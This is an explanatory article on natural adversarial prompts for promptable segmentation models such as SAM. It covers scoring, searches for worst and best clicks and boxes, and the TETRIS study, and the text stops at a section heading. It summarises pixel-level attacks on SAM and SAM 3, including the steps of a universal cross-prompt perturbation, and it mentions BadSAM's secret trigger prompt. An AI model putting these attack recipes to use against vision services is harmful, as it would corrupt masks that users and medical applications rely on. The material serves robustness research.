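# Natural adversarial prompts for image segmentation models

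## Promptable segmentation and what a natural adversarial prompt is

Image segmentation means marking which pixels of an image belong to which object. In promptable segmentation, a user points out one object with a click, a box or a few words, and a model returns a mask, the set of pixels it assigns to that object. People use such models to cut figures out of photographs and to outline organs in medical scans. Research groups also use them to label large image collections for training other models.

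Two users who want the same object will rarely click on the same pixel or draw the same box, and the masks they get back can differ a lot. A natural adversarial prompt is a prompt that a person could plausibly give, chosen because it makes the model's error as large or as small as possible. The word "adversarial" comes from security research, where it usually refers to pixel-level attacks, which make a model fail by changing the image itself, mostly in ways too faint to see. Natural adversarial prompts leave the image unchanged. They need not involve an attacker either, since researchers are looking for the unlucky click that an ordinary user might make.

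### How a click becomes a mask

Most of the research concerns Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) of 2023, its successors SAM 2, 2.1 and 3, and the models that other groups built on them. In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) built the original SAM from three parts.

The image encoder is a large neural network that turns the picture into a grid of 64 by 64 cells and summarises each cell with 256 numbers. It does nearly all the computing but runs only once per image. The prompt encoder turns the user's input into numbers of the same kind. For a click, it adds a code for the position to a code that marks the spot as object (a positive click) or background (a negative click). For a box, it produces two such sums, one for the top-left corner and one for the bottom-right, so the rest of the model receives little more than a pair of labelled points. The mask decoder, a small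 network, combines the prompt with the grid and computes how likely each pixel is to belong to the object. The pixels above a threshold form the mask.

Once the grid exists, the prompt encoder and mask decoder take about 50 milliseconds to run in a web browser, so a user can click, look at the result and click again. A researcher can also try a great many prompts on one image with fairly little compute, because the grid, which takes the most compute, doesn't have to be computed again.

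A single click is often ambiguous. Someone who clicks on a shirt may want the shirt or the person wearing it, and a model with only one output would learn to produce a blurred average of the two. SAM instead returns three masks for a single click, which often correspond to a whole object, a part of it and a subpart. It also estimates each mask's quality, and software normally displays the mask with the highest estimate. A small shift of the click can change which mask has the highest estimate, and the displayed outline then jumps from the person to the shirt.

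The 2023 paper included text prompts only as a proof of concept. SAM 3, which Carion, Gustafson and colleagues released in November 2025, accepts short noun phrases such as "yellow school bus". A phrase selects every matching object in the image, whereas a click, or a box used in its older role, selects one. Phrases can also be ambiguous. "Mouse" can mean an animal or a computer device, and "mirror" may or may not include the frame. Carion and colleagues had three experts annotate their test images and allowed for more than one valid reading.

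### Scoring a mask

To score a mask, researchers compare it with a correct mask, usually one that a human annotator has drawn or checked. Let TP be the number of pixels that both masks contain, FP the number that only the model's mask contains, and FN the number that only the correct mask contains. The two usual scores are intersection over union (IoU) and Dice:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Dice = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

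IoU is the shared area divided by the total area the two masks cover together. Dice is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two masks' areas. Both run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match), and papers often report them as percentages.

Suppose the correct mask has 100 pixels, the model's mask has 80, and they share 60. Then TP is 60, FP is 20 and FN is 40. IoU is 60/120, or 0.50, and Dice is 120/180, or about 0.67, so the same mask scores noticeably higher in Dice. For a single pair of masks, either score can be calculated from the other: Dice = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU). According to *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, computer vision researchers tend to prefer IoU and medical imaging researchers Dice, so comparing results across the two fields requires some care. For instance, a fall in IoU from 0.90 to 0.60 corresponds to a fall in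 Dice from about 0.95 to 0.75.

*From Formulas to Protocols* (2026) points out that the conversion between IoU and Dice doesn't hold for scores averaged over images. The two metrics can even rank two models differently. If one model has an IoU of 0.5 on each of two images and another has 0.2 and 0.9, the second has the higher average IoU (0.55 against 0.50) but the lower average Dice (0.64 against 0.67). Prompt experiments tend to produce this kind of uneven result, with good masks for some prompts and very poor ones for others.

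Papers on box prompts compute IoU between two boxes to measure how close a user's box is to a reference box, and between two masks to evaluate the segmentation result. Below, IoU means mask IoU unless boxes are named.

### How tests made their prompts before 2024

Until 2024 the prompts in nearly all published tests came from a computer. For clicks there was one standard recipe, the baseline click, which Sofiiuk, Petrov and Konushin (2021), in *Reviving Iterative Training with Mask Guidance for Interactive Segmentation*, set out precisely:

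1. Compare the model's current mask with the correct one and find every region where they disagree. Before the first click there is no mask, so the whole object counts as one missed region.
2. Take the region with the largest area.
3. Click on the point of that region that lies farthest from its edge. The click is positive if the model had missed the region and negative if it had wrongly included it.
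4. Run the model again and return to the first step.

The first click lands in the middle of a pizza, but on a snake it lands wherever the body is thickest. The test usually stops when the mask reaches an IoU of 85% or 90%, or after 20 clicks, and the model's score is the average number of clicks it needed. The best model of Sofiiuk and colleagues needed an average of 2.1 clicks to reach 90% on Berkeley, a standard set of test photographs. The score counts an object that reaches the target on the twentieth click the same as one that never reaches it.

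The standard box prompt was the tight box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains the correct mask. Some tests shifted its edges slightly at random.

Researchers used computer-made prompts for practical reasons. The baseline click goes back to *Deep Interactive Object Selection* by Xu, Price and colleagues (2016), who also trained their network on simulated clicks because collecting many click sequences from real users cost too much. Collecting real clicks is even harder for multi-round tests. A user's second click depends on the mask that the first one produced, so clicks recorded with one model are of little use for testing another. Researchers would have to recruit people again for every model and every round, as Antonov, Moskalenko and colleagues (2024) explain in *RClicks*. A fixed rule can be repeated without recruiting anyone and treats every model the same way. Using one was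 routine by 2022, when *FocalClick* (2022) described its clicks as following a "fixed strategy" and cited several earlier papers that did the same.

Xu and colleagues explicitly assumed that "the user clicks in the middle of the region of greatest error". The practice also rests on a larger assumption, that the score under this one ideal prompt predicts what people will experience even if they click somewhere else. There was reason to doubt this from the start, because both the baseline click and the tight box are computed from the correct mask, which is what a user of the software is trying to obtain.

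In 2021, Sofiiuk and colleagues noticed that models trained on clicks at the centres of error regions overfitted to the standard test and behaved unstably in practice when a user clicked near an edge. In the SAM paper, Mintun and colleagues replaced the central first click with a random point on the object and got comparable scores over 23 datasets. But those scores are averages over thousands of objects, and an average can stay steady even when the mask of a particular object changes greatly from one click to the next. *Prompt Engineering in the Segment Anything Model*, a 2025 survey by Jiang, Li and Cheng, lists this sensitivity to small shifts among the main difficulties with click and box prompts. It also reports a benchmark in which human prompts beat six automatic strategies by 29% in complex domains, so computer-made prompts do not always overstate a model's performance. Since 2024,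 studies of where real people click have tested this directly.

### The search for the worst and the best prompt

Instead of averaging over prompts, one can ask how far the result could move. Write x for the image, f for the model and M for the correct mask, and hold all three fixed. Let P be the set of prompts that a person might plausibly give for this object. Then:

worst-case IoU = the minimum, over all p in P, of IoU(f(x, p), M)

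best-case IoU = the maximum, over all p in P, of IoU(f(x, p), M)

gap = best-case IoU − worst-case IoU

The prompts that attain the minimum and the maximum are the natural adversarial prompts for that image and model.

The minimum shows the worst mask a reasonable user could get, and the maximum shows what the model can do with the object when the prompt suits it. If the maximum is high and the minimum is low, the model can outline the object, but whether it does depends on the prompt. If both are low, no sensible prompt will help. The gap alone can mislead, because a model that is bad under every prompt also has a small gap. In *BREPS*, a study of box prompts (Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026), the largest version of RobustSAM, a SAM variant, had the second-smallest gap of 15 models on a set of everyday photographs, at 14 percentage points. Its IoU when prompted with the tight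 box was only 34%.

Trying every prompt is rarely possible. An image of 1024 by 1024 pixels has about a million possible click positions. *TETRIS* (Moskalenko, Shakhuro and colleagues, 2024), a study of click prompts, reports that testing them all for a single image took more than four hours on one graphics processor. A box has four coordinates, which makes about a trillion combinations. Researchers therefore use one of two search methods instead.

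A white-box search uses the model's gradients to find the direction in which a small shift of the click, or of the box's corners, would reduce the overlap fastest. It moves the prompt slightly in that direction and repeats. Because IoU counts whole pixels, it has no useful gradient, so both studies instead use a smooth version of Dice, computed from the decoder's output before the threshold. A black-box search uses only the model's outputs. It tries prompts and keeps those with the most extreme results. It generally needs more trials, but it also works on a model whose internals are closed. It also suits phrases, which a gradient can't adjust in small steps because no wording lies halfway between "van" and "lorry".

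Neither kind of search is sure to find the true extremes. The real worst case may be worse than the reported one, so an imperfect search understates the gap, but a badly chosen P can overstate it.

The result depends almost entirely on P. If P contains all possible prompts, the worst case is uninformative, because a box around a patch of empty sky gives an IoU of zero for the dog below it. If P contains only the tight box, the gap is zero by definition. The useful choices lie between these extremes and are open to dispute. In 2024 Moskalenko and colleagues required valid clicks, meaning that a positive click had to fall on a part of the object not yet selected and a negative click on an area wrongly selected. They needed such a rule even for the best case, because without it the search placed clicks in the empty space between parts of an object. Those clicks produced excellent masks, but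 no user would choose them. A valid click can still be implausible. According to the 2026 paper, which has the same first author, the clicks found in 2024 could sit exactly on an object's outline, where real users rarely click.

A plausibility constraint can be a hard rule, under which a prompt is either in P or not, or it can be a penalty. With a penalty, the search for the worst prompt minimises IoU(f(x, p), M) + λ·c(p), where c(p) grows as the prompt looks less like one a person would give, and λ sets the penalty's weight. P then has no sharp boundary, and the reported worst case depends partly on the λ the researchers chose.

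Ambiguity makes the choice harder still. A click on the shirt is a plausible way to ask for the person. If the model outlines the shirt, its answer is sensible, but the IoU against the person's mask is low. This happens often. When Mintun and colleagues tested SAM on photographs of people, one random click gave a mean IoU of about 55%, and three clicks gave about 90%. A worst-case score for a single click therefore mixes real mistakes with reasonable interpretations the annotator didn't intend. Both are failures for a user who wanted the person, but they are different problems for someone trying to repair the model.

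### Three scores that are easy to confuse

A model's quality can be measured under the ideal prompt, on average over real users, and under the worst plausible prompt, and a model can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Moskalenko and colleagues measured all three for box prompts in 2026. The table gives their results, along with the best case, for two models on COCO-MVal, a set of 800 objects in everyday photographs.

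| IoU on COCO-MVal (%) | SAM, largest version | SAM 2.1, base-plus version |
|---|---|---|
| Tight box | 87.5 | 88.3 |
| Average over real users' boxes | 85.1 | 84.8 |
| Worst plausible box found | 74.7 | 57.5 |
| Best plausible box found | 89.0 | 90.7 |

SAM 2.1 leads by less than one point on the tight-box score but trails by 17 points under the worst plausible box. The user scores come from 50 objects, with boxes from 50 people for each, while the other three rows come from the full set of 800. A difference of two or three points between the first and second rows could therefore come from the choice of objects, but the 17-point gap could not, because both models were tested on the full set.

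The user average hides how much users differ. For a given object, the standard deviation of IoU across users was about 13 points for SAM and 14 for SAM 2.1.

The worst case shows that a plausible prompt can produce a bad mask, but not how often people will give such a prompt. Suppose one box in a thousand produces a bad mask. Someone editing a photograph can see the mistake and draw another box, but a team that labels a million objects without checking the masks will end up with about a thousand bad labels.

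## 2023 to 2026: attacks on the pixels, and how attacks on the prompt differ

Researchers first tried to make SAM fail by altering the image, and they published the first attack within weeks of the model's release in 2023. By September 2026, a single pattern of faint noise could stop SAM 3 from outlining almost anything, whether the user clicked, drew a box or typed a phrase. Prompt searches measure something different, though they use the vocabulary and much of the mathematics of this earlier work.

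### A small change to every pixel

A digital photograph stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A pixel-level attack adds a little to each of these numbers or takes a little away. Call the full set of changes r, the perturbation. For an image x, a prompt p and a model f, the attacker looks for the r that solves

maximise L(f(x + r, p), f(x, p)), with |rᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

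Here L measures how much the mask for the altered image differs from the mask for the original, and ε is the most that any one colour value may change. Papers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so an ε of 8/255 means at most eight steps on the original scale of 0 to 255. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a difference most people won't notice.

To find r, the attacker follows the gradient of L in small steps, as in a white-box prompt search, and trims any change larger than ε. The damage depends much more on the direction of the changes than on their size. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) note in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* that random noise fools models far less often, even when it is stronger.

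### Why an attack on SAM had to work for any prompt

The formula above contains one particular prompt. Attack-SAM (2023), the first attack on the model, removed the mask for a chosen click in this way. Croce and Hein (2023) point out in *Segment (Almost) Nothing* that the attacker has to repeat the search for every new prompt, and that a user can avoid the attack by clicking somewhere else. Lu, Yang and Wang (2024) found in *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation* that noise computed for a click or a box also had little effect when the user typed a phrase. Optimising the noise against hundreds of clicks at once helped only partly.

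Croce and Hein took the prompt out of the problem. Since every click or box on an image relies on the same grid from SAM's image encoder, they attacked the grid and solved

maximise ‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖², with |rᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where φ(x) is the encoder's output for the image x. The expression is the squared distance between the grid for the altered image and the grid for the original. It contains no prompt and no mask, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask for.

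They tested this on 589 objects in 100 photographs from ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, with the baseline click as the prompt. SAM's mean IoU fell from 59.9% to 16.7% at an ε of 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. At 8/255 it fell to 7.3%. Adding more clicks, up to four on the object and four off it, generally did not restore the object's mask.

An attacker can also look for one perturbation that works on every image, so that attacking a new picture takes no further search. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built an early one for SAM in *SAM Meets UAP*. Croce and Hein built theirs by summing the distance above over 100 training images. It needed a larger ε than noise tailored to a single picture. On new photographs, the mean IoU was still 59.0% at 1/255 but dropped to 11.2% at 8/255. Their perturbation had little effect on SEEM, a promptable model with a different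 encoder.

### From protecting artworks to blanking out SAM 3

Lu and colleagues wanted to use the attack as protection. An artist could add the noise to a picture before publishing it, so that strangers couldn't cut out the figures with one click. Because the artist doesn't know which model or prompt a stranger will use, Lu and colleagues tried to minimise the expected IoU across models and prompts. Pushing the encoder's output away from its output for the original picture had very little effect on other models. They got better results by pulling it towards the output for a warped copy of the same picture.

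On 1,000 images with nearly 99,000 masks, the mean IoU was 51.5% for the small version of SAM used to make the noise and 69.0% for the largest version. Only 23% of the largest version's masks had an IoU below 50%. The protection is weak because a stranger with a bigger model would still get a usable outline of most objects.

In *DarkSAM*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024) attacked the final masks. For each of 100 training images, they gave SAM ten random prompts and merged the resulting masks into a rough map of the objects. They then optimised one perturbation, shared by all the images, so that SAM would treat the mapped areas as background and the rest as object. The perturbation also distorted fine texture, on which SAM relies heavily, while keeping broad shapes intact. With an ε of 10/255, the mean IoU on SA-1B, Meta's training set for SAM, fell from 77.2% to 0.1% for a single click and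 from 89.4% to 5.2% for a box. The attack on boxes was weaker when the noise had been trained with clicks. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, such noise lowered the IoU for boxes only from 79% to about 62%.

SAM 3 gave attackers a new target, the model's estimate of whether the thing named in a user's phrase is in the picture at all. The model multiplies the score of every candidate object by this estimate, so a low enough estimate removes all the candidates, however good their masks are. In *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026) attacked this combined score, along with the encoder's output and the shape of the masks. Over five datasets, average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and outlining every matching object, fell from 59.4 to 18.7 at an ε of 8/255, but only to 56.7 at 4/255. The same noise worked on SAM 3.1. Wang and colleagues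 attacked only segmentation prompted by phrases.

A month later, in September 2026, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, covered clicks, boxes and phrases with one perturbation. Their method has four parts:

1. For each training frame, make several versions of every prompt. A language model rewords the phrase, the click moves to the left, centre or right of the object, and the box grows by 15% or 30%.
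2. Keep the phrase, the click and the box that make SAM 3 most confident that the object is present. These are the hardest prompts to defeat.
3. Adjust the shared perturbation to lower that confidence under all three prompts at once, with extra weight on boxes because they resist most.
4. For video, also disturb the information that SAM 3 carries over from earlier frames.

They trained the perturbation on 1,500 frames from SA-CO, the dataset released with SAM 3, with an ε of 10/255. For phrases on SA-CO images, the mean IoU fell from 87.5% to 0.1%. For clicks and boxes they tested it on frames from three other video collections:

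| Mean IoU (%) | Click, original image | Click, attacked image | Box, original image | Box, attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube-VOS | 74.2 | 0.1 | 88.2 | 4.2 |
| MOSE | 78.9 | 0.8 | 86.5 | 8.0 |
| DAVIS | 68.2 | 0.3 | 88.0 | 4.0 |

SAM 3 held up a little better on video, where the average over all prompts and datasets fell from 77.7% to 18.3%. Extra clicks recovered some of the loss, but not enough to be useful. Mean IoU on attacked videos was 7.5% with one click and 19.7% with five.

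The two SAM 3 studies report conflicting results on how well older methods work. Both retrained UAP-SAM2, an attack designed for SAM 2. Wang and colleagues found that it barely affected SAM 3, lowering average precision from 59.4 to 56.8. Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that it cut the mean IoU on images from 81.7% to 11.6%. The studies used different scores, prompts and values of ε. They also trained the attack differently, Wang and colleagues on 100 images in one pass and Zhou and colleagues on 1,500 frames in fifteen passes. A model that survives an attack in one of these comparisons may therefore have faced only a weak version of it.

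### The two searches side by side

| | Pixel-level attack | Natural adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The image | The click, box or wording |
| Numbers to search | About 3 million for an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels | Two for a click, four for a box |
| Limit on the search | No colour value may change by more than ε | A person could plausibly have given the prompt |
| Trying every possibility | Inconceivable | Feasible for clicks, too slow for boxes |
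| Is an attacker needed? | Yes | No |
| Use of the best case | Very little | Shows what the model can do with a good prompt |
| What a failure means for an ordinary user | Someone has tampered with the picture | The user's own next prompt could fail |

At an ε of 8/255, each colour channel of a pixel can take up to 17 values, so the number of possible perturbations has nearly 3.9 million digits, far too many to test them all and find the true worst case. With clicks, a researcher can test all million positions on a few images and see how close a faster search came to the true minimum. There are too many possible boxes to do the same, but Moskalenko and colleagues showed in 2026 that fixing a box's centre on the object leaves about a million, which they could test for some objects.

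The two searches also have different kinds of limits. The pixel limit, ε, is a proxy for whether people see the same picture, and anyone can check it by subtracting one image from the other, without knowing what users do. A plausibility constraint on prompts requires that knowledge, because distance in pixels doesn't measure how ordinary a prompt is. Two people's boxes may lie dozens of pixels apart and both be ordinary, while a click one pixel outside the object may be one that hardly anybody would make.

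The two kinds of search differ most in practical value when they look for the best case. A pixel search can also run in reverse, looking for a tiny change that corrects a mistake, as *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) proposed for classifiers, which sort whole images into categories. A user can't apply such a correction, though, without already knowing the right answer. Finding the best prompt also requires the correct mask, but the results can become advice for users. If the best boxes for a model tend to leave a small margin around the object, users can learn to do the same.

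### What researchers have meant by "natural"

In the 2016 paper, "natural adversarial images" are unaltered photographs that a classifier gets wrong but would get right after an imperceptible change. Later researchers used the term differently.

Zhao and colleagues (2017) used "natural" to mean realistic. They objected that images with adversarial noise are "not ones the classifier is likely to face when deployed". They instead used a generative network, which turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture, and searched for changes to those numbers, rather than to the pixels, that made the classifier change its answer. One result was a 5 with a fainter vertical stroke, which someone could have written by hand but the classifier took for a 3.

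Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, replaced ε with human judgment. They proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture that human judges unanimously agreed was clearly a bird or clearly a bicycle. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) used "unrestricted" in a similar sense, for large, visible changes that don't mislead a human viewer.

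In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 real photographs that a standard classifier got wrong, and did not alter them. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 pictures, removed the ones the classifier got right, and picked 80 by hand from the remaining 8,925. They estimate that people get about 90% of the whole collection right. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) uses the term the same way, for real images that a classifier mislabels.

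Work on prompts uses "natural" in both the 2017 and the 2019 sense. If a researcher records the boxes that fifty people draw and picks the one that gives the worst mask, that box is natural in the sense of Hendrycks and colleagues (2019), because a person drew it. A computer search for the worst plausible box produces one that is natural only in the sense of Zhao and colleagues (2017), since perhaps nobody has ever drawn it.

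### Security, reliability and where the division blurs

Pixel-level attacks measure security, meaning how well a model performs when someone is trying to make it fail. Prompt searches mostly measure reliability with honest users, who can make an unlucky click by accident. Adversarial noise won't arise by accident, so the near-zero scores for SAM 3 on attacked images don't indicate how well it will work for people editing their own holiday photographs.

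*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of attack rules as a security problem should give at least one realistic example of where those rules would apply. There are a few possible examples for pixel-level attacks on SAM. Lu and colleagues had image owners in mind, and Zhou and colleagues (2024) warn about services built on SAM, particularly in medical imaging. Prompt searches don't need such an example when the concern is accidents.

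Someone could still choose harmful prompts on purpose. A worker paid to label images could draw boxes that look careful but spoil the masks. In a dispute over a medical scan, one side could try a dozen reasonable boxes round a tumour and submit the smallest mask. If another program draws the boxes, an attacker could control the prompt indirectly by influencing that program. These cases are hypothetical, and there seems to be no published study of people doing this. Editing the mask directly is easier for anyone who has access to it, so harmful prompts would be useful mainly where others check the prompts or trust the model's output more than a person's. The closest existing work involves tampering with the model itself. BadSAM (2024), which Moskalenko and colleagues cite, retrained SAM so that one secret trigger prompt produced a mask the attacker had chosen beforehand.

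Robustness to one kind of attack probably doesn't guarantee robustness to the other. The attack by Croce and Hein corrupts the encoder's grid, while a prompt search leaves the grid unchanged and finds clicks or boxes that lead the small decoder to a bad mask. Training the encoder to resist noise won't necessarily make the decoder less sensitive to the choice of prompt. A model could also return the same good mask for every plausible click, yet return nothing once someone adds noise.

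Results from image classifiers are consistent with this. Brown and colleagues note that a defence against small pixel changes does not protect a classifier against small rotations of the image. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested classifiers on their difficult photographs, one trained to withstand pixel-level attacks got 1.68% right and an ordinary one got 2.17%. Both scores are too low for the difference to mean much, but the training didn't help.

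There is little evidence for promptable segmentation, but one experiment by Wang and colleagues is relevant to both kinds of attack. To defend SAM 3 against their noise, they prompted it for each object with four wordings, such as "all" or "the visible" followed by the noun, and kept only objects whose average score was high enough. On images without any noise, this cut average precision from 59.4 to 16.6, slightly below the undefended model's score under attack. Harmless changes of wording may therefore lower SAM 3's confidence a great deal, although the rule for combining the four answers could also explain the drop.

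No published study seems to have tested the same set of models against both a pixel-level attack and a prompt search, so it isn't known whether the models that resist one also tend to resist the other. RobustSAM's poor results with boxes don't answer this question, because the model was designed for degraded photographs, not adversarial noise.

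## Early 2024: searching for the best and worst clicks

In March 2024, Moskalenko and colleagues at Samsung Research published *TETRIS* in the proceedings of AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence. They searched for the clicks that produced the best and worst masks on unaltered images, while other groups were hiding noise in images. As far as they knew, nobody had tested interactive segmentation with this kind of search before.

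### Where people clicked

The team first checked whether people click where the baseline click lands. They chose 40 photographs, five from each of eight categories such as food, statues and wild animals, and recruited 600 people through a crowdsourcing site. Each person saw a photograph and a copy with the target object shaded, then clicked once on the object. Every photograph received 15 clicks.

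For a second round, the team ran these clicks through RITM, the 2021 model by Sofiiuk and colleagues, and picked the masks with the largest errors. In 40 of them the model had missed part of the object, and in 40 others it had included too much. Another 1,200 people each made one click to correct a mask.

The first clicks landed on average 15.5% of the object's diagonal away from the baseline click, which is 62 pixels on an object measuring 400 pixels from corner to corner. For second clicks, the average distance was 17.7% for positive clicks and 17.9% for negative ones, and a few clicks were half a diagonal away. Most people aimed near what they saw as the middle of the object. On a pizza this is close to the baseline click, but on a long, thin or irregular object it can be far away. People also clicked on eye-catching parts.

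Moskalenko and colleagues then compared the masks these clicks produced and found that the click's position significantly affected the mask's quality for more than half of the objects. This result doesn't depend on any search or plausibility constraint, since the clicks came from people who weren't trying to make the models fail. Distance from the baseline click was a poor predictor of the loss in quality. Second negative clicks were slightly farther from the baseline than second positive clicks, but the quality of their masks varied slightly less.

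The shaded copy may have influenced where people clicked. Antonov and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, later showed people a black-and-white silhouette of the target and noticed that they tended to click on its geometric centre. If the shading had a similar effect, the distances in ordinary use could be larger than 15.5%. Any such effect was probably weaker, because people could still see the object through the semi-transparent shading.

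### Trying every click on an image

Fifteen clicks cover very little of an object, so the team tried every pixel of an image as the first click and coloured each one by the IoU it produced. They made these maps for RITM, SAM and SimpleClick, another click-based model. Good and bad positions were often close together, and moving the click slightly could make the IoU drop sharply, even within a small patch that looks uniform to a person.

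One image of 1024 by 1024 pixels takes over four hours this way, so testing every pair of first and second clicks would take more than 470 years. An exhaustive search is therefore practical only for the first click, and only on a few images.

### The search, step by step

The faster method looks for a bad or good click near the baseline click:

1. Start at the baseline click.
2. Draw the click as a small disk. Most of the models receive clicks as an extra image layer with a disk at each clicked spot. The search draws the disk so that the layer changes smoothly as the disk moves, which lets it calculate how a small shift would affect the mask. SAM accepts raw coordinates, so for SAM the search adjusts those directly and uses the disk only to check the click's location.
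3. Calculate a loss with two parts. The Dice loss measures how badly the model's mask matches the correct one. The location loss is a penalty meant to keep the click in a sensible place.
4. Move the click one step with Adam, a standard gradient method, to make the mask either worse or better.
5. Accept the new click only if the IoU has changed in the desired direction and the location loss has not risen by more than 5%.
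6. Stop after at most ten steps. Keep the most extreme click found, along with its mask, and start looking for the next click from there.

The location loss uses a distance transform, a map that gives each pixel in a region its distance from the region's edge. The region is the part of the object that the model has missed for a positive click, or the area it has wrongly included for a negative click. The search adds up the distances under the disk, so the total is high when the click is deep inside the region and zero when the disk is completely outside. The paper doesn't state the sign of this term, but the loss has to rise as the total falls to keep clicks inside the region. The 5% margin allows for objects thinner than the disk, where even a precise click makes the location loss worse.

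The search takes about ten seconds per click on an image of 400 by 400 pixels. In a trial of 101 steps with RITM, the click moved most during the first few steps and less and less afterwards, so the team limited the search to ten steps. This limit also keeps the search local. At that image size the learning rate is 5, and Adam usually changes each coordinate by about that much per step, so the click can travel only tens of pixels. If the worst spot is on the far side of a large object, the search will probably miss it.

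The search is also greedy, meaning that it chooses each click only for its immediate effect. As a result, the "worst" sequence can end up better than the baseline. On one object, the worst first click for RITM gave an IoU of 50.0%, while the baseline click gave 95.0%. After the second click, however, the "worst" sequence led by 96.3% to 95.8%, and it was still ahead after ten clicks. Averaged over a whole dataset, the worst, baseline and best sequences ranked in the expected order.

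### Results for 23 models

For each object, the search produces two sequences of ten clicks, one chosen to keep the IoU low and the other to keep it high. The team plotted IoU against the number of clicks, measured the area under each curve and scaled it from 0 to 1. The result is close to the average IoU over the ten clicks. They called the two areas IoU-Min and IoU-Max, and the difference between them IoU-D.

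They tested 23 trained versions of eight models. Three of the models, SAM, SAM-HQ and MobileSAM, belong to the SAM family and account for seven of the versions. Four of the five datasets were standard: GrabCut (50 objects), Berkeley (100), DAVIS (345) and COCO-MVal (800). The fifth was their own, also called TETRIS, with 2,531 objects in 2,000 photographs, half of them pictures of people. Its median resolution is 12 megapixels, compared with at most 0.4 for GrabCut, Berkeley and DAVIS.

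The table shows some of the results on the TETRIS photographs. B, L and H stand for base, large and huge, the sizes of the image encoder.

| Ten-click IoU (%) | Worst sequence | Best sequence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleClick, H | 93.0 | 95.4 | 2.4 |
| SimpleClick, L | 92.8 | 95.4 | 2.6 |
| SAM, H | 88.9 | 93.9 | 5.0 |
| SAM, B | 86.0 | 93.6 | 7.6 |
| SAM-HQ, H | 86.0 | 95.0 | 9.0 |
| SAM-HQ, B | 79.6 | 94.2 | 14.5 |

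The best scores are within two points of one another, but the worst scores are more than 13 points apart. Of all 23 versions, SimpleClick H has the smallest gap between its best and worst scores on these photographs. SAM-HQ B's gap of 14.5 points is the largest for any model on any of the five datasets.

SAM-HQ is a version of SAM trained further to produce finer masks. In 15 comparisons with the SAM of the same size on the same dataset, SAM-HQ had the larger gap every time and the higher best-case score in 14. The extra training therefore seems to have improved the model's results with a good click but made it more dependent on getting one. Antonov and colleagues later found something similar on the TETRIS photographs. To reach an IoU of 90%, SAM-HQ B needed 16% more simulated human clicks than baseline clicks, the largest increase in the SAM family.

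Training data also affected the gap. SimpleClick models trained on COCO and LVIS, two large collections of labelled everyday photographs, had gaps of 2.6 to 3.2 points on COCO-MVal. Models of the same three sizes trained on SBD, an older collection, had gaps of about 5.7 to 6.5 points. The images in COCO-MVal come from COCO, so they resembled the first group's training images. On the TETRIS photographs, the two groups differed by at most 0.6 points.

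### Standard scores follow the best case

The standard test, which uses baseline clicks, ranked the 23 versions in nearly the same order as the best-case score did. On the TETRIS photographs, its rank correlation was 0.94 with the best-case score but only 0.68 with the worst-case score (1 would mean an identical order). Averaged over all five datasets, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.80. Choosing a model by its standard score therefore mostly selects for performance when the clicks are good.

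The largest versions of SAM and SAM-HQ show how this can mislead. On the TETRIS photographs, SAM-HQ scored slightly higher than SAM with baseline clicks (93.1% to 92.7%) but almost three points lower with the worst clicks (86.0% to 88.9%).

The limits of the scale probably explain part of this pattern. SAM H scores 92.7% with baseline clicks, so it can gain at most 7.3 points but could lose far more. It gained 1.2 points with the best clicks and lost 3.8 with the worst. Moskalenko and colleagues also report that finding better clicks was much harder than finding worse ones. The best-case ranking therefore probably resembles the standard one partly because the search had little room to change it.

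The ranking of models by gap changed considerably from one dataset to another. Between DAVIS and COCO-MVal, the rank correlation was below 0.2 for both ordinary IoU and boundary IoU, which counts only pixels near the outline. A model that is relatively insensitive to click position on one dataset may be among the more sensitive on another, so testing on a single dataset isn't enough to call a model robust.

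### What ten clicks hide about the first

The gaps in the table look modest because they cover ten clicks, and the sequences converge as a user adds more. Moskalenko and colleagues conclude that any sensible way of clicking will eventually give an acceptable mask, though it may take many clicks. They published the scores for a few individual objects, including this one for SAM H:

| IoU (%) after | 1 click | 2 clicks | 3 clicks | 4 clicks | 7 clicks | 10 clicks |
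|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst sequence | 8.4 | 10.2 | 57.0 | 77.3 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Baseline sequence | 8.4 | 10.2 | 77.8 | 86.0 | 96.0 | 96.4 |
| Best sequence | 82.2 | 93.3 | 95.1 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 96.5 |

The worst and best click sequences are 74 points apart after one click and 0.3 points apart after ten. Averaged over all ten clicks, with linear interpolation for those missing from the table, the gap is about 23 points, less than a third of the gap after the first click.

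The team chose this object as an illustration, so the numbers aren't typical. But they show that the ten-click score may not reflect the result someone gets from a single click. *EdgeSAM* (2023), a version of SAM made to run on phones, notes that many phone applications favour a single click.

In this example, the baseline click was as bad as the worst click the search found. The baseline click also did badly in two more examples for SAM H in the paper's supplement, with IoUs of 3.4% and 1.1%. The best first clicks for those objects gave 93.2% and 60.8%. The dataset averages show that the baseline click usually gives a good mask, but for some objects it gives a bad one.

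### Is a low score always an error?

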